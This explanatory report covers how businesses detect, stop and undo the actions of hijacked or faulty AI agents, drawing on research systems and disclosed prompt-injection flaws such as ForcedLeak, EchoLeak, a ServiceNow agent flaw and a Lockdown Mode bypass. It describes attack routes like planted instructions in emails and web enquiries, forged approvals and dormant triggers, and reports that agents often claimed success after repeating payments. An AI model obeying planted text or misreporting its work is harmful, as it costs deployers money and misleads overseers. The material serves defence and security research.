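Staufer, Feng and colleagues found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that nine of 30 agents explicitly let users choose among models from different AI developers. Choosing a model does not pin its version, so a retailer using one of these agents could still receive an unexpected update. Even pinning does little against a hijack, since an attacker's text may work just as well on the older model.

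### Logs as a product feature

A deployer has to know what an agent did before rolling anything back. Okta records tool calls, access attempts and authorization decisions, and customers can send these records to their own security monitoring system as they arrive. In November 2026 Okta added a log entry for requests that the gateway refuses because an administrator deactivated the agent after it received its token. That entry would help the retailer measure its time to contain. If the last accepted request came at 9.20 and the first refusal at 9.21, the retailer would know roughly when the gateway closed to the agent, but it would still have to check any route that bypasses the gateway.

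Microsoft's logs take more interpretation because Entra ID records agent activity under older, general categories. Creating an agent identity, for example, appears as "add service principal", the same label used for an ordinary application. Investigators have to check a separate field to see whether an agent was involved. They should learn this before an incident, because searching event names for "agent" could miss relevant events.

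Agent 365 also reports how many people use each agent, how long agents run and how often they produce errors. These figures start on the day a business activates its licence. A retailer that activates Agent 365 on the Monday after a Saturday attack will have no figures for Saturday, when a sudden jump in running time might have been the first sign of it. Even with the figures, the retailer would need more detailed logs to tell which refunds were false. If the vendor holds those logs, the retailer's right to see them depends on the contract.

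### What the 2025 AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues reviewed the documentation for a much wider range of products. They selected 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. Seven experts recorded 45 details about each, using only public material, and a second person reviewed every entry. They opened accounts and used demonstrations where possible, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% had replied by publication, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

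The Index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others can act autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let the deployer stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. To stop one misbehaving support agent, a retailer might also have to shut down the agents that track deliveries and order stock.

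The figure of 20 probably overstates what deployers can do. A stop button in a chat application lets a user interrupt a task, but a deployer may need to stop an agent serving hundreds of users at once. Pausing the agent also does not withdraw its credentials.

Stop controls matter most when agents run unsupervised. Staufer and colleagues name six business platforms whose agents often start work in response to an event, such as a new email, and complete it without human involvement. Copilot Studio is one of them, so its customers have reason to ask whether quarantine interrupts a task that has already begun. IBM watsonx and n8n are also among the six, and they have no documented way to stop agents that are running unattended.

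The Index's best-known figure is its count of gaps in public safety information. It covers eight types of information for each agent, including guardrails, sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), outside testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Business platforms did worst, with 69 of 104 entries empty. These gaps show how little a buyer can learn about an agent's risks before renting it, including how often the buyer might need to stop it. None of the eight types concerns stop controls, so the count does not show that deployers lack an off switch.

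The sample includes products from Google, Salesforce, ServiceNow, OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of them is among the four agents without a documented stop option. They may not all have one, however, because six of the 30 agents are counted neither as having a stop option nor as lacking one. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information of all eight types, while Salesforce's Agentforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offered optional guardrails but little information on built-in protection.

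The Index describes products as of December 31, 2025, before Okta's kill switch and the general release of Agent 365. Some vendors may since have added or documented controls. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single field and platforms that need software engineers, which probably explains why neither Intercom, a customer-service specialist, nor Amazon Bedrock AgentCore appears in it. The furniture retailer's support agent would likely be left out for the same reason as Intercom's. The retailer could learn more from a short trial before signing the contract, in which it starts a test refund, presses the off switch halfway through and checks whether the payment company still receives the request.

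## Experiments on containing agents and undoing their actions

A trial of this kind tests one product. Researchers have studied the underlying methods more systematically by making agents fail on purpose and measuring what it takes to stop and repair the damage. Most of their experiments use simulated services, and few include an attacker trying to defeat the response, so the results show what the methods can achieve in fairly favourable conditions.

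### Incident response inside the agent's loop

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into the agent itself. The software attaches to the agent's loop after each tool call and before the agent acts on a new plan. Developers write incident rules in more or less ordinary English, and each rule specifies a tool that triggers it, a condition to check and a remedy. In one example, a simulated household robot pours coffee onto a television that is switched on. The rule for pouring checks whether liquid has landed on an electrical appliance, and the remedy is to turn the appliance off and clean up the spill.

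AIR handles an incident in three steps:

1. **Detect.** After a tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool. The agent's own model then judges whether a rule's condition holds, using the latest result, the recent history and the state of the environment.
2. **Contain and recover.** If the condition holds, the agent carries out the remedy with its ordinary tools and abandons the original task.
3. **Prevent a recurrence.** The agent writes a new rule that describes the kind of plan behind the incident. From then on, AIR compares every new plan with that rule and blocks a match before any tool runs.

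Xiao and colleagues tested a coding agent, the household robot and an agent that uses a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Across 1,210 risky tasks, the agents caused 757 incidents, and AIR detected 729 of them (96%). It repaired more than nine in ten of the incidents involving the robot and the browser agent.

AIR repaired only a minority of the coding agent's incidents. It repaired all 122 in the categories where repair was possible, but the other 445 fell into categories that Xiao and colleagues treated as irreversible, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. For those, AIR could only try to prevent similar incidents in future.

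Detecting an incident took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and repairing it took another 11 to 26, depending on the agent. The checks also slowed safe robot tasks from 27 to 40 seconds and safe browser tasks from 65 to 91. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent finished only eight of its 35.

When the agents had to work out their own remedies instead of using ones written in advance, the robot's repair rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%, and both took longer. The blocking rules also reduced incidents. The coding agent caused 54 in a first round of 100 tasks, six in a second and none in a third. But all three rounds used the same tasks, so the improvement on unfamiliar ones could be smaller.

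These results may not hold when an attacker hijacks an agent. The researchers wrote their rules from the descriptions of the risks in the tests, whereas a retailer would have to guess what an attacker might try. AIR also relies on the agent's model both to recognise the incident and to repair it. An attacker whose text has misled the model about a refund might also mislead it about the incident check. Relying on AIR alone to stop an agent would be unwise.

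### What a checkpoint restores

If an agent cannot repair the damage step by step, someone may try to return the agent to a checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* reviewed 12 systems that save checkpoints and sorted them into three levels by what they restore.

Framework-level checkpoints save the agent's own progress, including its conversation, memory and remaining steps. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, use this kind. Workspace checkpoints mainly save the files the agent is working on. Cline, a coding agent, saves them automatically before or after changes, as does Hermes, a general-purpose agent, once a user has enabled checkpoints. Operating-system-level checkpoints save a whole virtual computer, including its files, memory and running programs. The cloud service E2B uses this kind.

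Even E2B cannot restore the payment company's ledger or the customers' inboxes, so an agent restored to its noon state may be working with a ledger and inboxes that have changed up to three o'clock.

The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored one random checkpoint per run and looked for five kinds of failure. The table gives the share of runs in which each kind appeared.

| Failure after restoring | LangGraph (framework) | CrewAI (framework) | Hermes (workspace) | Cline (workspace) | E2B (operating system) |
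|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked part of the agent's own state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| The outside world had changed in a way that mattered | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| A repeated step produced a different result that mattered | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% |
| The agent lost its record of an action outside | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | Under 1% |

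The workspace systems can restore files without restoring the whole conversation, so they mixed states from different moments. A coding agent might then remember that its tests passed, even though the files are back to the version before the fix. E2B avoided this by saving everything at once.

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems by safety because the systems save checkpoints at different times. They also include any difference that could change a task's outcome, which is a broad definition of a security failure. Still, the researchers picked 30 of the failures and turned every one into an attack. In separate demonstrations, they got agents to release malicious code as verified, forward mail from the wrong mailbox and pay an invoice twice on one approval. None of these attacks required tampering with a checkpoint.

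Lost records of outside actions were rare mainly because most of the tasks took place on a local machine. An agent that issues refunds acts on outside systems all day, so the researchers built 96 further workflows involving payments, messages and changes to online resources. They interrupted each one between the action and the note recording it. When the agent acted first and made the note afterwards, recovery failed in 90 of the 96 workflows, typically by repeating the action. When it made the note first, recovery failed in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. Because every workflow was interrupted at that point, these figures don't measure how often crashes happen there. They do rule out the simplest repair, changing the order of the two steps.

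Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default, so a busy agent may overwrite every clean one before anyone notices a hijack.

### How a lost reply turns into a second payment

Suppose an appliance shop owes a customer 500 euros for a broken washing machine, and its agent handles the refund. The platform running the agent saves a checkpoint. The agent then asks the payment company to refund order 8812, with the reason "machine damaged". The payment company sends the money, but its reply gets lost. The platform assumes that the agent has crashed and restores the checkpoint, in which the refund has not yet been requested. The agent asks again, this time with the reason "arrived broken". Because the wording is different, the payment company treats this as a new request, and the customer ends up with 1,000 euros.

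Ordinary software avoids this with an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the receiving service acts on it only once. Some programs compute the key from the contents of the request. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this works badly for agents, because the model writes each request afresh. The shop can either use a key that stays the same however the agent words the request, or check the payment company's ledger before trying again.

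| Safeguard | What happens to the second request | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | The payment company treats it as new | €1,000 |
| Key computed from the wording | New wording produces a new key | €1,000 |
| Fixed key, such as "refund-8812-1" | The payment company recognises the key and does not pay again | €500 |
| Ledger check, first refund already listed | The shop's software finds the refund and sends nothing | €500 |
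| Ledger check, first refund still in transit | The software finds nothing and sends the request | €1,000 |

The fixed key has to exist before the first attempt, in a place that the restoration doesn't erase. Ordinary software should create the key and resend the original request word for word. The payment company Stripe, for example, rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. This prevents a second payment, but the agent may see only an error message and try again with a new key.

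The last row of the table is harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly one payment unless the shop knows how long a request may stay in transit. The first request may be lost or just slow, and the ledger looks the same in both cases until a slow request arrives. If the request was lost, the agent must eventually send another or the customer gets nothing. But an agent that resends after an hour will pay twice if the original arrives later than that.

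Li tested this in a simulation of six business services, using nine recent models and 25,930 runs. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56% of runs.

Waiting before the check helped if the delays were short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait gave the right result in 84% of runs and lengthened the average task to 50 minutes of simulated time. Automatically attaching a key to every action gave the right result in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the second.

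*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found many more duplicates after a lost reply. The study ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. Two small open models completed 84% of the tasks in normal runs, but recovered from a lost reply in only 47% of the tasks they had completed normally. When software simply re-sent failed requests, duplicates appeared in 53% of trials. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, with duplicates in 58%.

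The automatic resending probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, because it gives the model no chance to check the ledger first. In Li's test, similar software cut the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%. A deployer whose model normally checks the ledger could therefore still pay twice because of a retry setting in the platform.

Keys also have no effect unless the receiving service supports them. Only three of the 12 test tasks in Sah and colleagues' study used a service with that support. When the researchers added it to all 12, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 12 simulated tasks with one fault each, but the direction of the effect agrees with Li's results.

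Agents' own reports are also an unreliable way to detect repeated actions. Li's agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs in which they repeated an action. The shop would have to find the extra 500 euros by comparing its list of approved refunds with the payment company's records.

### Holding actions back and reversing them

Keys prevent repeated actions, but they don't help with a refund that should never have gone out. Wang, Wen and colleagues compare several experimental recovery systems that handle outside actions differently.

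Cordon holds outgoing actions in a queue and releases them only after checking them as a group. If the furniture retailer discovered a hijack while the false refunds were still in the queue, it could discard them and would have nothing to recover. The queue delays actions, though, and the retailer needs a rule or a person that can recognise a false refund. If the queue released everything automatically after ten minutes, it would protect the retailer only if somebody noticed the attack within that time.

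Planarian lets actions go out immediately but records a compensating action for each change to an outside system. Rolling back restores the local state and then carries out the compensating actions. This suits changes that the business can still reverse on its own authority. For example, the retailer can cancel a discount code that the agent issued by mistake, unless the customer has already used it. Planarian helps little with a refund that has already reached someone's bank account.

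ACRFence keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. If a restored agent tries to repeat one, the system can return the recorded result instead of carrying out the action. In the washing machine case, the agent would learn that the refund had gone through, if the log contained the result. AgentRewind restores the agent's context and working environment together and gives the agent information about the failed attempt. It works only in environments that allow a snapshot, which excludes a payment company's systems.

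The systems are research projects described mostly in preprints, and the comparison doesn't rank them by performance. With all of them, a business still has to check with outside services to find out which actions have already taken effect. For money transfers, holding the action back looks like the best option where customers can tolerate the wait, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on the recipient's cooperation.

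Wang, Wen and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to see which controls might have helped. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake again. In 34 runs the error was followed by a response, usually a retry or a new plan, but none completely removed it.

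An AI model did the labelling for this study, and the judgements about what would have helped are untested. The runs consisted of question answering and programming, with no changes to other companies' systems, so they can't show how often a business could recover a payment. They suggest that the furniture retailer should look for the cause before restoring Friday's version of its agent, because the false refunds will return if Friday's instructions already contained the flaw.

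### Graduated containment or a full stop

A business can repair the damage later, but it has to decide within minutes how much of the agent to switch off. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue in *MI9* for restricting a misbehaving agent in stages. Most of them worked in risk management at the bank Barclays, and their main example is a trading agent. Stopping it partway through a series of trades may leave the bank with a risky position that the next trade would have covered. An abrupt stop can also corrupt the agent's records or disable an agent that supervises others.

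MI9 has four levels of containment:

1. **Closer monitoring.** The agent keeps working, but a person has to approve high-risk decisions.
2. **No new plans.** The agent may finish its current task and then waits for a review.
3. **Fewer tools.** The system withdraws some tools or makes them read-only.
4. **Isolation.** The agent runs in a closed environment where its tools return realistic but fake results.

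An emergency stop remains available if these fail. The level depends on the violation and on how much independence the agent has. If a restricted agent has started sub-agents, the restrictions can extend to them.

A full stop is most justified when an attacker has hijacked the agent. The second level lets the agent finish its current task, which may be the attacker's. The third works only if the business knows which tools the attacker is using. The fourth lets investigators see what the agent tries to do next, but the agent must not keep talking to real customers, or it will promise them refunds that the business has not paid.

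Stopping the whole agent also costs money. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent handles 60 conversations an hour, ten of them about refunds, and each one costs $6 if a member of staff has to take over. Stopping the agent for two hours costs $720, while removing only its refund tool for the same period costs $120. If an attacker is getting $320 an hour in false refunds through the agent, either measure prevents a further loss of $640, so removing the tool is much better on these figures.

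The calculation changes if the attacker is also reading customers' orders, which the smaller measure would allow to continue. The retailer is unlikely to know whether this is happening in the first minutes. For a suspected hijack, it seems safer to stop everything, withdraw the credentials and then restore one function at a time, because the retailer can make up for slow service but can't retrieve leaked data. Graduated containment makes more sense for a malfunction with a known cause, or for an agent whose sudden absence is dangerous. Even then, the business could prepare a safe way to stop, such as having a person take over open trades.

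Sah and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that interruptions do damage. They made four multi-step workflows fail partway through a change. Automatic resending recovered none of the runs. Checking the state first recovered 26%, all in one workflow where the agent could see what was missing and had a permitted way to finish. These were technical faults, not deliberate stops, but a kill switch pressed at the wrong moment could leave similar half-finished changes.

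The evidence for MI9 itself is weaker. Google's Gemini models wrote the 1,033 test scenarios and matching activity logs, and a Gemini model also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations, compared with 94% for a combination of standard monitoring tools, but blocked only 58% of attempted violations as they happened. Wang, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs testing in live use and against attackers. They did not compare graduated containment with a full stop, so the case for choosing one over the other still rests on reasoning and examples.

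### What a deployer can add to a hosted agent

The furniture retailer rents its agent and cannot change the code, so it could use AIR, which needs access to the agent's loop, only if the software company installed it. The software company would also have to set up any checkpoints of the agent's memory and progress, although the retailer can back up its own order database. MI9 would work only in part. If the agent reveals its actions but not its plans, as some do, the retailer could withdraw tools from it but could not stop it from making new plans. Wang, Singhal and colleagues also warn of blind spots where an agent relies on opaque outside services.

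The retailer has more options where the agent's requests enter the retailer's own systems. Li placed recovery software inside an MCP server, the program through which an agent reaches its tools. The software worked with three existing agent products (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI) without changes to the products. It attached keys, checked for earlier actions and blocked repeats that it could not verify.

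A retailer that runs its own MCP server could do the same for refunds and add a queue for large ones. As with Okta's gateway, this works only if the software company sends the agent's requests through that server. The payment company also has to accept keys. Without keys, Li's software allowed duplicates in 68% of runs with a delayed request, compared with 7% when every service accepted them.

Some protections need no extra software between the agent and its tools. In one of Sah and colleagues' tasks, the database rejected repeated changes, and no duplicates occurred even when requests were resent automatically. The appliance shop could ask its payment company to cap the refunds on each order at the price the customer paid. If the washing machine cost 500 euros, the second refund would fail, whatever key or wording the agent used.

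Neither keys nor caps would stop a hijacker who requests one plausible refund on each of many orders. An approval queue could, if the hijacker cannot bypass it. The retailer's own server should therefore hold the payment credential, so that someone who breaks into the software company cannot steal it there and bypass the queue. If every refund in the earlier weekend theft had needed the bookkeeper's approval, all 156 false ones would still have been in the queue at nine on Monday, but honest customers who asked for refunds that weekend would also have been waiting.

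## Security researchers' tests of live business agents

An approval queue protects the furniture retailer only if the bookkeeper can tell a false refund from a real one. Outside researchers who test agents already in use have found ways to mislead both the agent and the person checking it. Their reports are also evidence of who could fix the flaws, how long the fixes took and what a deployer could do in the meantime.

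### What support agents did for a stranger

In 2026 Inti De Ceukelaire presented tests of customer-service agents at DEF CON 34, a security conference in Las Vegas. In a few weekends, without automated scanning tools, the tests earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, according to Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's *Hacking AI customer service agents* (2026). De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties.

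Many of the attacks worked because the agent did not properly check who was writing to it, so a stranger could pass for a customer. In others, attackers planted false information where the agent would later read it. The table lists the main kinds of action and what a deployer would still have to deal with after switching the agent off.

| What the agent did for the attacker | What remains after the deployer switches it off |
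|---|---|
| Sent a phishing email from the company's own support address | The email in the victim's inbox |
| Disclosed a customer's account details | The attacker's copy of the data |
| Passed on login codes that other services had emailed to the support mailbox | The attacker's access to the company's accounts at those services |
| Issued a refund because of a forged approval | The missing money |
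| Repeated a false discount offer from a page on the company's website | The page, which the agent will read again |

The case in the last row is harder to roll back. If the retailer cleared the agent's memory and restarted it, the agent would pick up the false offer again the next time it read the website, so someone has to find and delete the page first. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe an instruction that stays inactive in an agent's stored context until a particular email triggers it, so an agent that behaves normally for a day after an attack may still be unsafe.

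Some of the attacks targeted the human reviewer. An email can show the reviewer a harmless message while the agent reads different text, and a forged approval can look like it came from a colleague. In the write-up's example, such an approval leads to a $4,200 refund. A bookkeeper who reads only the conversation might approve that refund too, so it makes more sense to check each refund against the order database.

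Companies took some of these problems more seriously than others. They paid bounties for several reports, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire expect most security teams to treat the basic phishing trick as useful information rather than an urgent flaw. A related report, about login codes leaking through the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser, ended with the status "Won't Fix". The write-up is better evidence of what agents can do than of how fast businesses respond. It doesn't break down the $50,000 by company or give the time each fix took, and it often uses placeholder company names, which makes it hard to tell a documented case from an illustration.

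A deployer can reduce the risk before a fix is available. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Carl Heaton (2026), a technology adviser who sells this kind of review, suggests listing every action the chatbot can take and asking the vendor how it verifies an email's sender. Heaton also recommends a second check, ideally by a person, on anything that moves money, data or access. The furniture retailer could go further and stop its agent from acting on any emails, while still letting customers who have signed in on the website use it.

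Agents that serve staff have similar weaknesses. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, also presented at DEF CON 34, describes a month of attacks on two assistants that employees used through the messaging service Slack. The assistants acted through service accounts with more access than the person making the request had. Locking one employee's account would therefore not limit what an intruder already using the assistant could reach.

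### How long four fixes took

The disclosures of four flaws in widely used products include enough dates to show how the vendors responded.

**ForcedLeak** was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An outsider could put instructions for the agent in a sales enquiry submitted through a web form called Web-to-Lead. When the agent later processed the enquiry, customer data could leak to an outside address. Noma Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later but does not give timelines for fixes, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. In September, Salesforce began to block agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Nudge Security reports that Salesforce also secured an expired web address that was still on its trusted list.

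**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A single email could make Copilot leak data it had access to, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that customers were exposed without having changed any settings.

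The security company AppOmni found a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-12420, in ServiceNow's software, which many large companies use for internal services such as IT support. AppOmni showed that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could pose as that employee and direct an AI agent with the employee's permissions. In AppOmni's demonstration, the agent created an administrator account for the attacker. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the attacker received those requests and could approve them.

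**The Lockdown Mode flaw** affected an optional ChatGPT security setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and outside services. OpenAI offered the setting to enterprise customers in February 2026 and to personal and smaller business accounts in June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode does not keep planted instructions out of what ChatGPT reads, but it should make it harder for stolen data to leave. The security company Check Point found a way around it through a feature for previewing web pages. In the desktop app, the bypass could leak data without the user clicking anything, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

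Most customers did not know about these flaws before they were fixed, so the interim measures in the table are precautions they could have taken without that knowledge. Some come from the researchers' later advice, and others follow from how the attacks worked.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Made public | Who applied the fix | Interim measure open to the deployer | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
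| ForcedLeak | July 28, 2025 | September 8, 2025 (42 days after the report) | September 25, 2025 (17 days after the fix) | Salesforce | Filter web enquiries or keep the agent away from them | None reported |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 (90 to 150 days after the report) | June 11, 2025 (11 to 41 days after the fix) | Microsoft | Limit what Copilot can read | None, according to Microsoft |
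| CVE-2025-12420 | October 23, 2025 | October 30, 2025 (7 days after the report) | January 12, 2026 (74 days after the fix) | ServiceNow for customers it hosts; others had to upgrade | Require a second login factor for linked accounts; disable unused agents | No evidence of any when made public |
| Lockdown Mode flaw | Date not given | September 18, 2026 | November 5, 2026 (48 days after the fix) | OpenAI | Keep sensitive data out of ChatGPT; avoid strangers' shared chats and custom GPTs | None reported |

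The ranges for EchoLeak cover any day in January and any day in May. The public date for the ServiceNow flaw is the date of its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE, although ServiceNow had emailed customers on the day of the fix.

These intervals don't show which vendor is fastest, because some flaws are much harder to fix than others. ServiceNow initially replaced a credential and removed the powerful example agent that AppOmni had used. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes" and warns that customers may have built agents with the same weakness. The intervals also begin with the researcher's report, so they exclude any time the flaw existed before then.

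Even the quickest fix took a week, which is far too long to wait during an attack. The deployer would have to cut off the agent, then decide how much of it to keep off until the vendor fixed the flaw. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent works eight hours a day and, as before, handles 60 conversations an hour at $6 each. Keeping the whole agent off for the 42 days that ForcedLeak took to fix would cost $120,960. If the flaw affected only refunds, removing just the refund tool for that time would cost $20,160. A separate switch for each tool therefore saves much more during a long wait than in the two-hour example.

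### When the vendor makes the fix

A fix on the vendor's servers can protect every customer at once. Microsoft said customers did not need to do anything about EchoLeak (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). OpenAI also fixed the Lockdown Mode flaw on its own servers (TechRadar, *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*), and Check Point retested it afterwards (Duggan, 2026, *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*). This suits a small retailer, which may have nobody available to install an urgent update on a Saturday.

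With the ServiceNow flaw, by contrast, customers that ran the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves. Well-organised customers could do so the same day. Any that had not installed it by January were still exposed when AppOmni published a detailed account of the attack.

Hosted customers may also need to check that they have the fix. ServiceNow updated "the majority of hosted instances" on October 30, according to The Hacker News (2026), but it is unclear when the rest were updated. AppOmni says hosted customers need take no action, but they could confirm they have the fix by comparing their installed version with the list of fixed versions. Coverage of ForcedLeak was less clear about who had to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* urged customers to apply the patches immediately, although Salesforce had already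 put its restriction in place.

The disadvantage is that a customer cannot make the fix or speed it up. If an Agentforce customer had learned of ForcedLeak in August 2025, it could have asked Salesforce for a date for the fix, but Salesforce's policy was not to give one. The customer would have had to restrict the agent or accept the risk.

Most customers could not make even that choice, because they did not know they were exposed. Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready makes sense, because an early announcement would also inform attackers. But customers who don't know about the flaw have no reason to turn off the agent or look for signs of an attack. Whether the vendor has to warn them privately depends largely on the contract.

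The secrecy also affects how long a deployer needs to keep its logs. ForcedLeak became public 59 days after Noma reported it, and EchoLeak became public 131 to 161 days after Aim Labs reported it. At the time of each disclosure, a business with 90 days of logs could have searched back to the ForcedLeak report but not to the EchoLeak one. Because both flaws existed before anyone reported them, a thorough search would need even older logs.

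Such a search matters because a vendor's fix doesn't undo what an attacker has already done. If someone had used the ServiceNow flaw to create an administrator account in early October, the account could have remained after the update. An enquiry containing planted instructions could likewise remain in an Agentforce customer's database. Nudge Security advised customers to search recent enquiries for unusual phrasing and text that looked like instructions. Although Salesforce could stop the leak for everyone, each customer was better placed to judge which of its enquiries looked wrong.

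On ServiceNow, an agent that was switched on could be open to abuse even if nobody had connected it to a chat channel, so a business might believe it had no agent to shut down while one was available to an attacker. ServiceNow's management tool can list agents unused for more than 90 days, and AppOmni recommends reviewing and disabling them. AppOmni sells security products for ServiceNow, but this measure doesn't require buying one.

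The Lockdown Mode case is more awkward because the flaw was in the control a worried customer might have turned on. If an employee had given ChatGPT a suspicious document, the business might have enabled Lockdown Mode for everyone and let staff keep working with confidential files, even though the route Check Point found was still open. A deployer that suspects a hijack would be safer if it also removed access to sensitive data, so that containment doesn't depend on a single setting.

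### Which flaws become public

Published flaws are a poor sample of all the flaws in business agents, because they are the ones that somebody found, reported and usually saw fixed. Researchers have more reason to test a product with many customers or a vendor that pays bounties, so a small company's support agent may never be tested carefully. A vendor that ignores a report may also leave no fix date to publish. The intervals in the table probably make vendors look more responsive than they are on average.

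AppOmni, Noma, Aim and Check Point have a commercial reason to publicize dramatic discoveries, because they all sell security products. AppOmni calls its ServiceNow finding the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone has uncovered. The dates and the vendors' confirmations are more reliable than such rankings.

A survey that selects products regardless of whether anyone has reported flaws in them partly avoids the problem. *Wild Chatbots* (Landerer, Martinez and colleagues) examined 20 chatbot plugins for websites and found serious vulnerabilities in eight (40%), which more than 1,500 websites used. Many website chatbots can only reply, so that rate doesn't carry over directly to agents that issue refunds, but it does suggest that weaknesses are common even where no one has published a disclosure. New attacks also appear quickly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four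 research teams published attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

The absence of known exploitation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a hijacked agent is hard to spot in the logs. Microsoft was well placed to say that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, but its customers could do little to check. Security companies found all four flaws before any known attack, so the disclosures show how vendors respond to a researcher's warning, but not how quickly a business using the agent would notice a real attack.

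## Incident reports: how long containment and recovery took

Five publicised incidents between July 2025 and May 2026 were documented well enough to time at least part of the response. In two, an attacker broke into an AI company and used the access its customers had granted. In another, strangers got Meta's support assistant to send them password reset links for other people's Instagram accounts. In the remaining two, which involved no attacker, a coding agent deleted a business's database and the business had to recover it.

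### Salesloft Drift: one theft, hundreds of customers

Drift is a chat agent that businesses use to talk to potential buyers. Its vendor, Salesloft, stored the tokens that connected Drift to each customer's other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Salesloft says an attacker had access to its account at GitHub, a service for storing software code, for months up to June 2025. CyberScoop reported that the attacker then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. More than 700 organisations were affected, according to SC Media.

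Most of the timeline comes from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory by Google's security researchers.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 8 | Attacker | Began exporting data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| August 9 | Attacker | Read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
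| August 18 | Attacker | Made the last known exports |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesloft and Salesforce | Told Cloudflare, one of the affected customers |
| August 26 | Salesloft and Google | Made the theft public |
| August 28 | Google | Announced that the theft went beyond Salesforce; revoked the Drift Email tokens |
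| August 28 | Salesforce | Disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products |

The attacker first counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in each Salesforce system, then copied the contents. One query could return up to 10,000 support cases. Afterwards the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could still work out what had been stolen.

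Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens 12 days after the first known export and two days after the last, so the revocation may have prevented very little theft from Salesforce. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had its data stolen between August 12 and 17, according to The Record. It learned of the problem on August 23, after Salesloft had already cut the connection. Being able to disconnect faster would not have helped Cloudflare, but an alert on August 12 might have saved most of the data.

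The first revocation also missed some of the stolen access. Revoking the Salesforce tokens did not affect the Drift Email tokens, which Google had issued. Google revoked those on August 28, so containment took eight days for email, compared with less than a day for Salesforce. The only known use of the email tokens was on August 9, so the delay may have done no harm, but the responders did not know that on August 20.

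Salesloft's early advice was based on this narrower view of the breach. On August 20, a notice on Drift's website asked administrators to re-authenticate their Salesforce connection (IT Brew, 2025). Customers who did so gave new tokens to a platform that an attacker had recently broken into. Eight days later, Google advised treating every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, and Salesforce cut the connection again. A deployer in that position would do better to wait to reconnect until the vendor can explain how the attacker got in, even if sales staff have to go without the chatbot for longer.

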